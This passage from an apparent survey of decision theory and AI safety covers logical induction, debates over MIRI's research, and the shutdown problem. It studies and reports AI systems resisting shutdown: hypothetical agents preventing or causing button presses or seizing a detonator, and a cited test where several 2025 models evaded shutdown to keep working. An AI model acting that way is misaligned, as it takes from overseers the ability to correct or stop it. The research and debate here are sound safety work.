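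A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the maximum possible value of the trader's holdings grows without limit while the minimum never falls below some fixed loss. The possible values are those the holdings would have under each way of labeling sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far and the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no fast trader exploits it.

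Some invented prices show how this standard forces a reasoner to think well:

| Fault in the prices | What a trader does | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence costs 40 cents and its denial costs 50 | Buys both | 10 cents, whichever is true |
| A price swings between 30 and 60 cents for ever | Buys at 30 and sells at 60 | 30 cents for each swing |
| "The nth digit of π is a 7" costs 6 cents for every large n | Buys a share in each digit | 4 cents a share on average |
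| Every sentence of a kind that always turns out provable costs 80 cents | Buys each one and waits for the proof | 20 cents a share |

The trader in the top row doesn't need to know what the sentence means. The trader who bets on π has to limit how many unsettled shares it holds. If it bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, its possible losses would grow without limit, so its winnings would not count as exploitation. A logical inductor must eventually correct all four faults. For the digits of π, it will settle on a price near 10 cents, provided no fast method predicts them better.

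Carnap had also required that nobody could offer his robot a set of bets on which it was certain to lose. But a bookmaker who has calculated a digit of π can always win money from someone who hasn't, so only a reasoner that knows all of mathematics can fully meet Carnap's requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the requirement by limiting the time the bookmaker has to think.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues listed twelve features that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner of this kind in a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). One of these, avoiding extreme confidence without proof, goes back to Carnap. They used only two of these features to design logical inductors: a computer can run them, and fast traders can't exploit them. They then proved that the other ten follow. This is the best evidence that the betting standard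 captures something general about good reasoning.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty and explains why a simpler market would not have been enough. If shares paid out only when someone found a proof, their prices would measure whether a sentence is provable. Shares in a sentence that nobody can prove or refute would then be worth nothing, and so would shares in its denial. Logical inductors avoid this because one of the two sentences is true in every consistent assignment, so the two prices must add up to $1 in the long run.

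### The program and its limits

The program that Garrabrant and colleagues wrote down takes a list that contains every fast trader and, on day n, combines the first n of them into one trading firm. It includes a version of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on, and gives trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). The first trader's $1 version therefore has a weight of 1/4, and the tenth trader's has 1/2048. These weights limit the firm's total losses to $2, but if any one trader could grow rich without limit, the firm would too. The program then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing that day, which prevents the firm, and therefore every trader on the list, from growing rich without limit.

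Such prices always exist because traders have to change their orders gradually as prices change. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy at every price that makes it true and sell at every price that makes it false, no price would be stable. Because they have to reduce their orders smoothly as the price approaches 50 cents, buying and selling balance at some price. For sentences of this type, that price gets closer and closer to 50 cents.

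Putnam built his sequence of black and white balls in much the same way, by making each ball the opposite of what the machine predicted. His proof still applies, and a logical inductor never learns to predict such sentences. But Garrabrant and colleagues require it to learn only the patterns that a fast program can produce. Producing this pattern takes about as long as running the inductor, and the inductor is slower than any of the traders. They obtained a computable learner by no longer requiring it to learn every computable pattern.

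They also stated that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". The program is extremely slow, and it cannot choose which questions to work on. For example, a machine running a ferry could not direct the program to calculate the height of the tide before sailing.

The guarantees also apply only in the long run. An inductor still meets the criterion if we replace its prices on any finite number of days with nonsense, so a designer could test one for a million days and learn nothing about whether it meets the criterion. She also cannot calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could give, for every provable sentence and any level below $1, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level. She could then determine whether any sentence was provable by looking for a proof while also checking for a price that was below some level after the day given for that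 level. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence stays some distance below $1. But no program can determine whether every sentence of arithmetic is provable, so no program can calculate these days.

The program also updates its beliefs in a way that is not very transparent, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged. This is awkward for a result whose main purpose is understanding, though the criterion itself is short and clear.

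"Logical Induction" (2016) compared its method to Solomonoff induction. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but its basic idea of consulting many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising the complicated ones is now common in machine learning. Scott Garrabrant and his coauthors hoped that engineers would likewise borrow logical induction's idea of consulting experts who can point out an inconsistency without knowing the subject. They also expected theorists to use logical inductors in place of the all-knowing reasoners of economics and game theory.

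Logical induction, MIRI's best theory of belief, also raised a new problem because it did not fit updateless decision theory, the theory of choice that Dai had developed. An updateless agent chooses its plan using its initial beliefs, on the assumption that they already cover everything it might learn. As Demski explained in an online discussion, a logical inductor starts out almost completely ignorant and adds new structure to its beliefs over time, so a plan chosen at the start would be a poor one.

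### What decision theory research is for

That discussion followed a 2018 statement by Bensinger about why MIRI worked on decision theory. He denied that the aim was to make AI systems "decision-theoretic" and added that he didn't know what that would involve. The researchers were interested in confusing problems, such as what it means to consider an action one will not take, because these showed that no one fully understood good reasoning.

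Bensinger compared the situation to building a machine that reasons about probabilities without knowing probability theory. Enough trial and error might succeed, but the builders could not tell in advance which designs were promising, or find the root cause when something went wrong. Soares used the example of a rocket. Building one looks nothing like discovering that gravity weakens with the square of distance, but an engineer who knows that law has a much easier job.

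Dai gave his own account in 2019. He thought decision theory research could help people to:

- learn about the nature of rationality and of philosophy, including whether people can make real progress in decision theory
- understand how an AI might fail because its way of making decisions is flawed
- make progress on related puzzles, such as free will and coordination between agents
- put human rationality on firmer foundations.

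He also said the research was not meant to provide a correct decision theory as a specification for a superintelligent AI or as a target for such an AI to approximate, and that it was not meant to support arguments that a particular AI had no flaws in its decision-making.

A commenter objected to the second denial, arguing that if people can't verify that a machine is free of such flaws, they have little reason to trust it to fix them. Dai replied that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw, that any definition might itself contain one, and that no amount of searching can show that none remain. He preferred to work out how a machine could do philosophy well, just as someone factoring a large number should look for a method instead of trying divisors by hand. He guessed that a slightly wrong method of doing philosophy is more likely to correct itself than a slightly wrong decision theory,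 because people's way of doing philosophy might be on course to become correct, while their decision theory does not seem to be.

Dai's account also shows that the defenders disagreed. Soares and Fallenstein wanted designers to have a formal explanation of why a particular machine could be expected to behave well. Dai ruled out a similar purpose for his own research.

### Four cases for the research

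In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the arguments for this kind of research into four cases. MIRI uses the word *deconfusion* for research meant to make a subject clear enough to think about.

| Case | What it claims | Who has supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research has some value for safety | Dai |
| Deconfusion | People can't align advanced AI while they are so confused about what agents are | Bensinger, Demski, Soares, Yudkowsky |
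| Precise specification | An exact theory would let people build an agent they understand from the ground up | Demski, who expects this to be possible eventually |
| Prediction | An exact theory would let people predict roughly what any agent will do | John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher |

The argument from incidental utility is the easiest to defend, but it isn't a reason for a donor to prefer this research to anything else. The other three are arguments that this research is the most important kind of safety work and that alignment is impossible without it.

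Rice and Manheim explain the difference between precise specification and prediction with a little logic, building on a distinction that Demski drew in 2020. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict how an advanced system x will act. Precise specification needs a theory that makes P(x) true of at least one system:

∃x P(x)

Prediction needs a theory that makes it true of every system:

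∀x P(x)

A harbour authority that licenses every ferry scheduler on the market has to understand all of them, including those their makers can't explain, while a company that writes its own scheduler from first principles has to understand only that one.

Prediction therefore requires much harder mathematics. But a theory that covers one system helps only if people use that system. If a rival releases a powerful machine that nobody understands, understanding its own scheduler will not protect the company. Wentworth's version of prediction is also less ambitious than it sounds. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to the laws governing single particles but lets physicists make useful predictions about gases that they could never calculate particle by particle.

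Rice and Manheim put the whole dispute into one expression. In their account, the research is promising if

AI safety matters, and safety research on machine learning is unlikely to be enough. At least one of the following is also true: an imprecise theory of rationality would help, someone can find a precise theory and it would help, or someone can find a theory that predicts the behavior of any agent.

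Suppose a donor gives AI safety a 0.9 chance of mattering and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that research on machine learning won't be enough. She gives an imprecise theory of rationality a 0.3 chance of helping. She gives a precise theory a 0.2 chance of existing and a 0.5 chance of helping if it does, and a predictive theory a 0.05 chance of helping. If these judgements are independent, the chance that at least one kind of theory helps is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.40, so research on these theories has about a 0.18 chance of being promising. If a critic convinces her that no precise or predictive theory exists, that chance falls only to 0.135. If he convinces her instead that imprecise theories are useless, it falls to about 0.065.

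The judgements would not really be independent, but the example shows why someone can reject exact theories of rationality and still support the research. The expression requires a precise theory to be useful but doesn't require the same of a predictive theory, although Rice and Manheim mention that critics could deny that a predictive theory would be useful as well. It also doesn't require any of the theories to be developed before the machines are built.

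### Dewey, Christiano and Shah

Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the foundation Open Philanthropy, assessed MIRI's research in 2017. He noted that AIXI and Solomonoff induction were very close to what MIRI was trying to produce, but did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. A complete description of ideal reasoning might be too demanding to use in any practical machine. He tentatively gave the research a 25 per cent chance of being applicable. He also thought it 75 per cent likely that other work was more promising, particularly work on machines that learn from people how to reason.

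Dewey's examples are strong evidence against precise specification, since nobody has built a useful machine by following AIXI's formula. They are weaker evidence against deconfusion, because AIXI doesn't have to be built to be useful for that purpose. Researchers used it as an exact setting to show how a bad prior can ruin an agent and why an agent might seize control of its reward. Dewey could still ask whether these insights changed how anybody builds real systems, and none of the defenders' examples shows that they did.

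Christiano doubted that an exact theory of good reasoning exists. In a 2017 summary of his views, Jessica Taylor listed the intuition that the details of reasoning well are probably "messy". If good reasoning consists of thousands of special tricks, a short theory will leave most of them out. Soares and Fallenstein's chess example suggests a partial reply. A chess program may judge positions by many rules that nobody can summarise, but the tree of possible moves still defines exactly the problem those rules are meant to solve. This reply works only if someone can define the problem of general intelligence as exactly as that of chess.

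Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who worked on machine learning, thought MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to build on. In his view, people can stack one theory on another only if each is very accurate. If each step of an argument is right 80 per cent of the time, a conclusion three steps away is right only about half the time. Physicists have built long chains of very accurate theories, and satellite navigation, for example, relies on relativity. Shah expected a theory of rationality to support one step at most, but getting from a theory of ideal agents to a safer machine takes several.

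This argument is a stronger objection to deconfusion than Dewey's, because a better understanding of agents improves safety only through a series of further steps. Soares had already said in 2017 that he expected the benefits to be diffuse. He thought a basic grasp of how agents consider alternatives would help people understand the first very capable systems in general, and so address many different failures, including some that nobody has thought of. Diffuse benefits depend less on any single step succeeding, but they are much harder to check.

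In the discussion of Bensinger's statement, Shah argued that updateless decision theory and logical induction do little to explain AlphaGo, which plays Go, or OpenAI Five, which plays a video game. He expected the same to be true of the first powerful AI systems. Daniel Filan replied that older theories of decision, games and probability had helped people a lot to understand and build such programs, so new ones might too. Shah agreed that this was possible but thought there would not be enough time. He thought that if powerful AI came soon, it would come from machine learning, and he expected direct work on those methods to make the first systems safe. People could then use those systems to help solve the deeper problems before building anything much more powerful.

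Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, added in 2020 that research on the safety of machine learning reduces confusion too. If so, the need for deconfusion is not by itself a reason to prefer the mathematical approach.

### Momentum or fitness

Ngo had earlier given the name *realism about rationality* to an assumption he saw behind MIRI's programme. He compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum exactly and apply the definition to anything that moves. Fitness is a useful idea, but nobody can write down the fitness function of an actual animal, because it depends on too many details of where and how the animal lives. Ngo thought people who expected an exact theory of rationality were treating rationality like momentum, and he suspected it was more like fitness.

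Demski reviewed the essay critically in 2020. He said that he and people close to MIRI were nearer to the view that "rationality is like fitness", and that little depended on the answer. Biologists can't write down an animal's fitness function, but they still consider fitness important. In his analogy, MIRI was urging biologists to invent the theory of evolution, while its critics told them they didn't need one. He had written in 2018 that he didn't believe in a true rationality or a true decision theory "out there in the world". He worked on the subject because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless while people were still so confused about what those words describe.

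Shah was not persuaded. He argued that a biologist who wants to know how antidepressants work learns more by studying what happens to an animal that takes one than by studying what makes animals fit. He could think of hardly any way that a better mathematical understanding of fitness had affected ordinary people, whereas genetics, which makes exact predictions, had affected them a great deal. Ben Pace objected that nobody would have found the mathematics of natural selection without the general insight that living things are products of selection for reproduction. Shah thought this insight would have had little influence without the mathematics.

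Both of them could be right about biology. Biologists learned from Darwin what kind of explanation to look for, and most of the practical benefits came later from more exact theories. An imprecise theory of rationality could likewise be worth having even if no engineer ever used it directly. But the benefit would come more slowly than MIRI needed, because its researchers wanted the theory to be ready before very capable machines were built.

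Ngo accepted some of Demski's criticism and now distinguished understanding how something works from understanding its nature. People knew how voltage, current and resistance were related long before they knew that a current in a wire is a flow of electrons. He had thought that MIRI was studying how intelligence works, and now took it to be studying what intelligence is. But he still thought its approach was wrong. AIXI, logical induction and most of decision theory describe what happens as an agent becomes more and more intelligent, and he doubted that "perfect rationality" means any more than "perfect fitness" does. He suggested that studying how intelligence works in particular cases would be a better way to learn what it is.

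Demski partly agreed, saying his own recent research had moved away from that limit. But he thought Ngo had misjudged logical induction, whose main contribution was to make rationality more bounded. He said MIRI had inherited the idea of a perfect reasoner from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to take it apart and fit it into the physical world. Ngo replied that this would make little progress if the idea was incoherent. If AIXI isn't worth studying, he argued, then AIXItl probably isn't either.

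Demski also thought poorly of AIXItl, but his reason was that its designer learns little from forcing an uncomputable definition into a computer. Garrabrant and colleagues, by contrast, had to replace the old standard of coherence with a new one to get a computable reasoner. The new standard led to theorems about self-knowledge and trust that could not be stated under the old one.

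## Changing the theory so that agents accept shutdown, 2015–2026

Ngo and Demski disagreed about how to study intelligence, but neither defended the perfect reasoner of classical decision theory. Other researchers still wanted to use a formal theory to design agents, but changed its criteria for a good design. Most of their work concerns whether a capable agent will let people switch it off.

### The shutdown button

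In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with people who are trying to correct it. Such an agent lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and any new agents it builds are corrigible too. An ordinary maximiser of expected utility has reasons to resist correction, because staying in operation helps it achieve almost any goal.

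Soares and colleagues studied a small version of the problem, in which a machine has a shutdown button. The machine acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the machine acts again. The programmers have written one utility function, which may contain mistakes, for normal operation and another that rewards shutting down. The obvious design uses the first function if nobody presses the button and the second if somebody does.

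How this machine behaves depends on how much utility it gets from shutting down. Suppose a ferry scheduler expects 10 units of utility from a normal year, and there is a 0.5 chance that the harbour master will press its shutdown button. The scheduler can interfere to lower that chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Interfering reduces its utility by 1 unit if it keeps running.

| Utility of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
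|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

The scheduler resists shutdown if the reward for shutting down is too low, and tries to get itself shut down if the reward is too high. Soares and colleagues thought seeking shutdown could also be very dangerous, because a machine that can't reach its shutdown button might deliberately do harm to make somebody press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) considers this problem less serious and recommends building machines that want to be shut down. Such a machine would turn itself off if it escaped human control, which would also warn people that it had become dangerous.

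In the middle row, the scheduler leaves the button alone only while a normal year is worth about 10. If it wins a contract that doubles the year's value, it again has reason to prevent a press. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent to the explosion. The version Soares and colleagues examined adds a correction term to the utility of shutdown, so that the machine always expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed.

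Soares and colleagues found two faults in this method. One is that the machine acts as if nobody will press the button. Suppose its year will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the machine only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the year is worth 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 as well, so the machine builds the arm, as if pressing the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. They noted that critics had accused evidential decision theory of recommending similar behaviour.

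The other fault concerns what the machine builds. If it writes software for cranes and diggers, it will not give up even a little utility to make them stop when somebody presses the button, because the correction makes up for whatever it loses in a shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) counts a system as shut down only if any subagents it created have shut down too, and an indifferent machine has no reason to meet that standard. Soares and colleagues suspected that no simple combination of the two utility functions would work. They suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, but did not know what could replace it.

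### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) kept utility maximisation but had the machine maximise a human's utility instead of its own. The machine doesn't know exactly what that utility is, and treats the human's decision to switch it off as evidence about it. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for her decision. If it waits, a rational human lets it go ahead only when the action is good for her.

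Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, later illustrated the game with a robot assistant that has to decide whether to book a hotel. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) retells the example, calling the robot Rob and the person it assists Alice. Rob can book Alice an expensive hotel, and thinks its utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking it has an expected utility of 10, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. If Rob asks first, there is a 0.6 chance that Alice will agree, in which case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking straight away, so Rob gains by giving Alice the power to stop it. The surveyor's report on the boat was valuable for the same reason.

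Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking a rational human is never worse for the machine than the alternatives, whatever it believes about her utility. Asking is strictly better if the machine is uncertain whether its proposed action would be good or bad for her. Her decision has to depend on her utility, because the machine would learn nothing from a switch pressed at random and would have no reason to wait.

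In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell presented this result as a step towards "provably beneficial" AI. He proposed replacing machines that pursue a fixed objective with machines that pursue human preferences and start out uncertain what those are. Such a machine still maximises expected utility, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their approach as a generalisation of the classical rational agent. The classical theory leaves the agent's ends open, and in Russell's proposal the machine learns them from people.

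Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty about utility is not enough. Suppose the designers tell a machine to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by complaining if it does something alarming. The machine may investigate which drugs satisfy people most, and then resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them. It is uncertain about what satisfies people but not about whether satisfaction is the right goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limit. In their game, the machine can learn about its objective only from the human's use of the switch. A machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself.

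### Mistaken humans and confident machines

The result weakens if Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer. In the table, she is equally likely to err whether or not she would like the hotel. Rob is more confident in Neth's second case, where the range is −10 to 90, and certain in the bottom row.

| Rob's belief about the hotel's utility | Book without asking | Ask, no errors | Ask, 2% errors | Error rate above which Rob won't ask |
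|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 10 | 18 | 17.5 | about 31% |
| Between −10 and 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 39.7 | about 1.2% |
| Exactly 40 | 40 | 40 | 39.2 | 0% |

Sometimes the machine is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Making every machine extremely uncertain would not solve the problem either, because such machines would often fail to do useful things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that this loss of usefulness grows as the machine has more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the compatible result that, if the human is only boundedly rational, a machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

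Designers turned to machines that are uncertain about human preferences because they couldn't write down the right utility function. Neth argues that human error brings this difficulty back. When people can err, whether the machine defers to them depends on its starting beliefs about their preferences, which are presumably just as hard to get right. A machine with strange starting beliefs may conclude that a person's refusal was a mistake. Russell had discussed a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and Neth points out that a confident enough machine might carry it out without asking anyone.

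Neth also doubts that a machine will always seek to learn what people prefer. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditionalisation. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may rationally refuse evidence because it might be misleading. A real machine also can't be certain that it will conditionalise, because exact conditionalisation takes too much computation in general. A proof that relies on strong assumptions may therefore not apply to real machines, and weakening the assumptions may leave very little that can be proved.

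Neth's objections are stronger against the word "provably" than against the design, because a machine that usually asks may still be safer than one that never does. Neth replies that a single failure could be irreversible and nobody has given a good reason to expect failures to be rare.

Even a perfectly rational human may not be enough to make an agent accept shutdown if each has private information. Suppose a scheduler knows which boat is in dock and the harbour master knows the tide, but neither can tell the other. The four combinations of boat and tide are equally likely, and staying in port is worth 0.

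| Value of sailing | High tide | Low tide |
|---|---|---|
| Large boat | 3 | −1 |
| Small boat | −5 | 3 |

If the scheduler always asks, the harbour master should refuse at high tide and agree at low tide, for an average of 0.5. They do better if the scheduler sails the large boat without asking and asks only about the small one. When asked, she then knows that the small boat is in dock, so she agrees only at low tide, and the average rises to 1.25. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that the best joint plan can involve sometimes acting without asking, but does not establish how often such cases arise in real life.

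### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) calls this kind of work *constructive decision theory*. Decision theorists usually study how people choose or how a rational agent would choose, whereas constructive decision theorists study how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way. A designer can then adopt an axiom because of the behaviour it produces, and drop it if that behaviour is dangerous, even if ideally rational agents would satisfy it. Formal theories can therefore aim at designing artificial agents without aiming to make them ideally rational.

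Thornley wants agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. He expects a solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that these conditions lead to the desired behaviour, and a way of training agents to satisfy them. The theory would then serve as a standard for designing agents, since the agents themselves need not calculate anything from the conditions.

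His three theorems explain why the problem is hard:

- The First Theorem concerns agents that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If an agent prefers that the button stay unpressed, it will try to prevent a press. If it prefers a press, it will try to cause one.
- The Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
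- The Third Theorem concerns patience. The more an agent cares about the future, the more it will pay now to influence the button later.

A scheduler that earns 1 unit a day until it is shut down illustrates the Third Theorem. If it values each day half as much as the day before, all the days from tomorrow onwards are worth a total of 1 unit to it today, so it will give up at most 1 unit to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. If it values each day 99 per cent as much as the day before, it will give up as many as 99 units. The first scheduler is easier to shut down, but its impatience would make it bad at planning.

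The First Theorem applies to more agents than expected utility maximisers, but only if their preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. The agents must also prefer a higher chance of what they like better, plan by predicting their own later choices, and not care whether they have tampered with the button, apart from its effects. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one condition of the theorems, so Thornley uses the conditions as a list of places to look for a solution.

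In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the First Theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. An urgent request is evidence that continuing would be disastrous, so an agent that wants to avoid disaster should become more willing to stop. An agent that cares about human wishes would also mind having tampered with the button after such a request, which violates the theorem's last condition.

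This is a good objection to using the theorem to predict that capable agents will resist shutdown. It is less helpful to a designer who doesn't know whether her agent cares about human wishes, because she needs the shutdown button most if it doesn't.

### A gap in the agent's preferences

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness, the axiom that an agent must either prefer one of two outcomes or be indifferent between them. The agent should have preferences only between *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions) of the same length, measured as the time until shutdown. A ferry scheduler of this kind would rather carry 200 passengers than 100 before a shutdown at one week, but would have no preference between either of these and carrying 1,000 passengers before a shutdown at five weeks.

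Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent, because any small improvement to one option breaks indifference. Suppose the scheduler were indifferent between carrying 100 passengers in one week and 1,000 in five. Since it prefers 200 in one week to 100, it would also have to prefer 200 in one week to 1,000 in five, which would give it a reason to get itself shut down early. Thornley uses the term *preferential gap* for a lack of preference that can remain after one option is slightly improved. Armstrong's method has to restore indifference whenever the agent's prospects change, but a preferential gap needs no such adjustment.

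The agent must also behave well when it doesn't know when shutdown will come. Suppose that if the scheduler leaves the button alone, it is equally likely to run for one week, with a utility of 10, or for five weeks, with a utility of 50. Interfering reduces the utility by 1 in either case but raises the chance of the longer run to 0.9. Expected utility rises from 30 to 45, so a maximiser interferes. Thornley's proposed agent instead compares the options separately for each run length. Interfering gives it 9 instead of 10 in a short run and 49 instead of 50 in a long one, so it leaves the button alone. If interfering didn't reduce the utility, neither option would be worse at any length, and the agent might choose between them at random.

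Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will have more money if you don't pay. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as Thornley's agent ignores its own influence on how long it runs. The comparison is accurate, but the taxpayer cares about going to jail, whereas the designer doesn't want her agent to care how long it runs.

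Ignoring this influence can still make an agent less useful. A delivery robot that counted a flat battery as shutdown might have no reason to recharge itself, so someone else would have to decide to keep it running. Thorstad calls such losses a *safety tax*, and argues that we need better evidence about how strongly agents would resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept them.

### Training agents to have the gap

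*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested the proposal in gridworlds, simulated grids in which an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. The agent has a limited number of moves before shutdown, but can get more moves by moving onto a button.

They trained the agents with a reward that shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. Suppose an agent earns 1 for collecting all the coins it can in a run, and each repeat of a length multiplies the reward for that length by 0.9. Four long runs earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44, while two long and two short runs earn 3.8. An agent that can't remember its earlier runs does best by choosing the length at random each time and collecting every coin it can.

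Two measures summarise the behaviour:

Neutrality = −Σ p(l) × log₂ p(l)

Usefulness = Σ p(l) × c(l) / m(l)

Here p(l) is the chance that the run has length l, c(l) is the average number of coins the agent collects in runs of that length, and m(l) is the highest possible average. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time has a neutrality of 1, and one that chooses the longer run nine times in ten has a neutrality of about 0.47. Thornley and colleagues found that simple agents learned to be both useful and neutral.

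The usefulness measure leaves out the safety tax. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before shutdown, or 100 if it presses the button first. An agent that always presses the button collects 100 coins, while a neutral agent averages 50.5, but both have a usefulness of 1. Thorstad notes that the experimenters were aware of this.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger neural networks and to language models. In the gridworlds, the agents they trained with two standard algorithms scored 11 and 18 per cent higher on usefulness than agents trained with an ordinary reward. They also trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then gave them a kind of choice that had not come up in training, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports these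 results:

| Model | Average chance of paying, before → after | Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

The first column of results is more relevant to a machine that chooses at random according to these probabilities, although the second looks like a near-complete success. If Qwen had a 0.30 chance of paying on each of ten independent occasions, it would pay at least once 97 per cent of the time. An agent with exactly the preferences Thornley describes would never pay. The training therefore carried over to a new situation, but did not give the models the full pattern of preferences. Nobody can infer from two small models and a set of simple choices how a much more capable agent would behave, particularly one that could recognise a test or delay shutdown in ways its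 trainers had not considered.

### Whether the gap would last

A capable agent might also have reasons to fill the gap in its preferences. The usual objection to incomplete preferences is the money-pump argument, that a series of acceptable trades could leave the agent worse off. The ferry scheduler might exchange a one-week run with 200 passengers for a five-week run with 1,000, and then exchange that for a one-week run with 100. It could avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one it had already given up. But after the first exchange, it would then always choose the five-week run over the one-week run with 100 passengers, as if it preferred a later shutdown.

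A designer could accept some bad trades for the sake of safety. A more serious problem would arise if trying to avoid them gradually gave the agent preferences about when it shuts down, or if the agent rewrote its own program to complete its preferences. The experiments so far have not tested agents that can do either over a long period.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with uncertainty about what people want, as in the off-switch game. It also uses non-Archimedean utilities, which rank one good so far above another that no amount of the second makes up for losing the first. Such a ranking could stop a machine from disobeying in order to succeed at its task. But Soares and colleagues had warned that a machine built to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use valuable resources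 to check repeatedly that it could shut down.

### Shutdown requests to language models

Tests on language models give some evidence about whether AI systems already resist shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three leading models of 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept working 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt also told them to comply with shutdown, the rate dropped to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

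Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. Some of the original behaviour therefore probably came from conflicting or unclear instructions, which a designer can fix without changing the agent's preferences. *ShutdownMod* (2026) can test this in more situations by inserting a shutdown request at any point in a recorded task. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether its trusted operator sent the request.

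## Agents produced by training, 2023–2026

Developers built the language models in these shutdown tests by training neural networks to predict text, then adjusting them by rewarding some responses over others. They did not derive the models from a theory of rationality, and they did not have to write down a utility function for the finished agent. Expected utility theory may still describe such agents. According to one well-known argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept trades that leave it worse off, so agents should come to resemble expected utility maximisers as they grow more capable.

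### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It will pay a penny for any swap it likes. It starts with an apple and £10, and a trader offers it a banana, then a carrot, then an apple. After three swaps it has its apple back and £9.97. After 333 rounds of these swaps it has the apple and one penny. An agent that ranked the carrot first, the banana second and the apple third would have stopped after two swaps, with the carrot and £9.98.

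Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, uses the same three foods and builds the general argument from three premises:

1. For every axiom of expected utility theory, a trader could lead an agent that violates the axiom into a guaranteed loss.
2. Very capable AI systems will not be open to this kind of loss, because people, market competition and other AI systems will have put so much work into making them competent.
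3. Knowing that a system behaves as if it maximises expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

Steve Omohundro and Yudkowsky inspired the argument, and Bales rejects all three premises as they stand. The first fails because an agent can violate the axiom of continuity without a trader leading it into a guaranteed loss. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires it to choose a gamble between A and C over a certainty of B when the chance of A is high enough. An agent that violates this might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some catastrophe, another to avoid a 0.1 per cent risk, and another to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. That looks excessive, but the agent reduces its risk with each payment.

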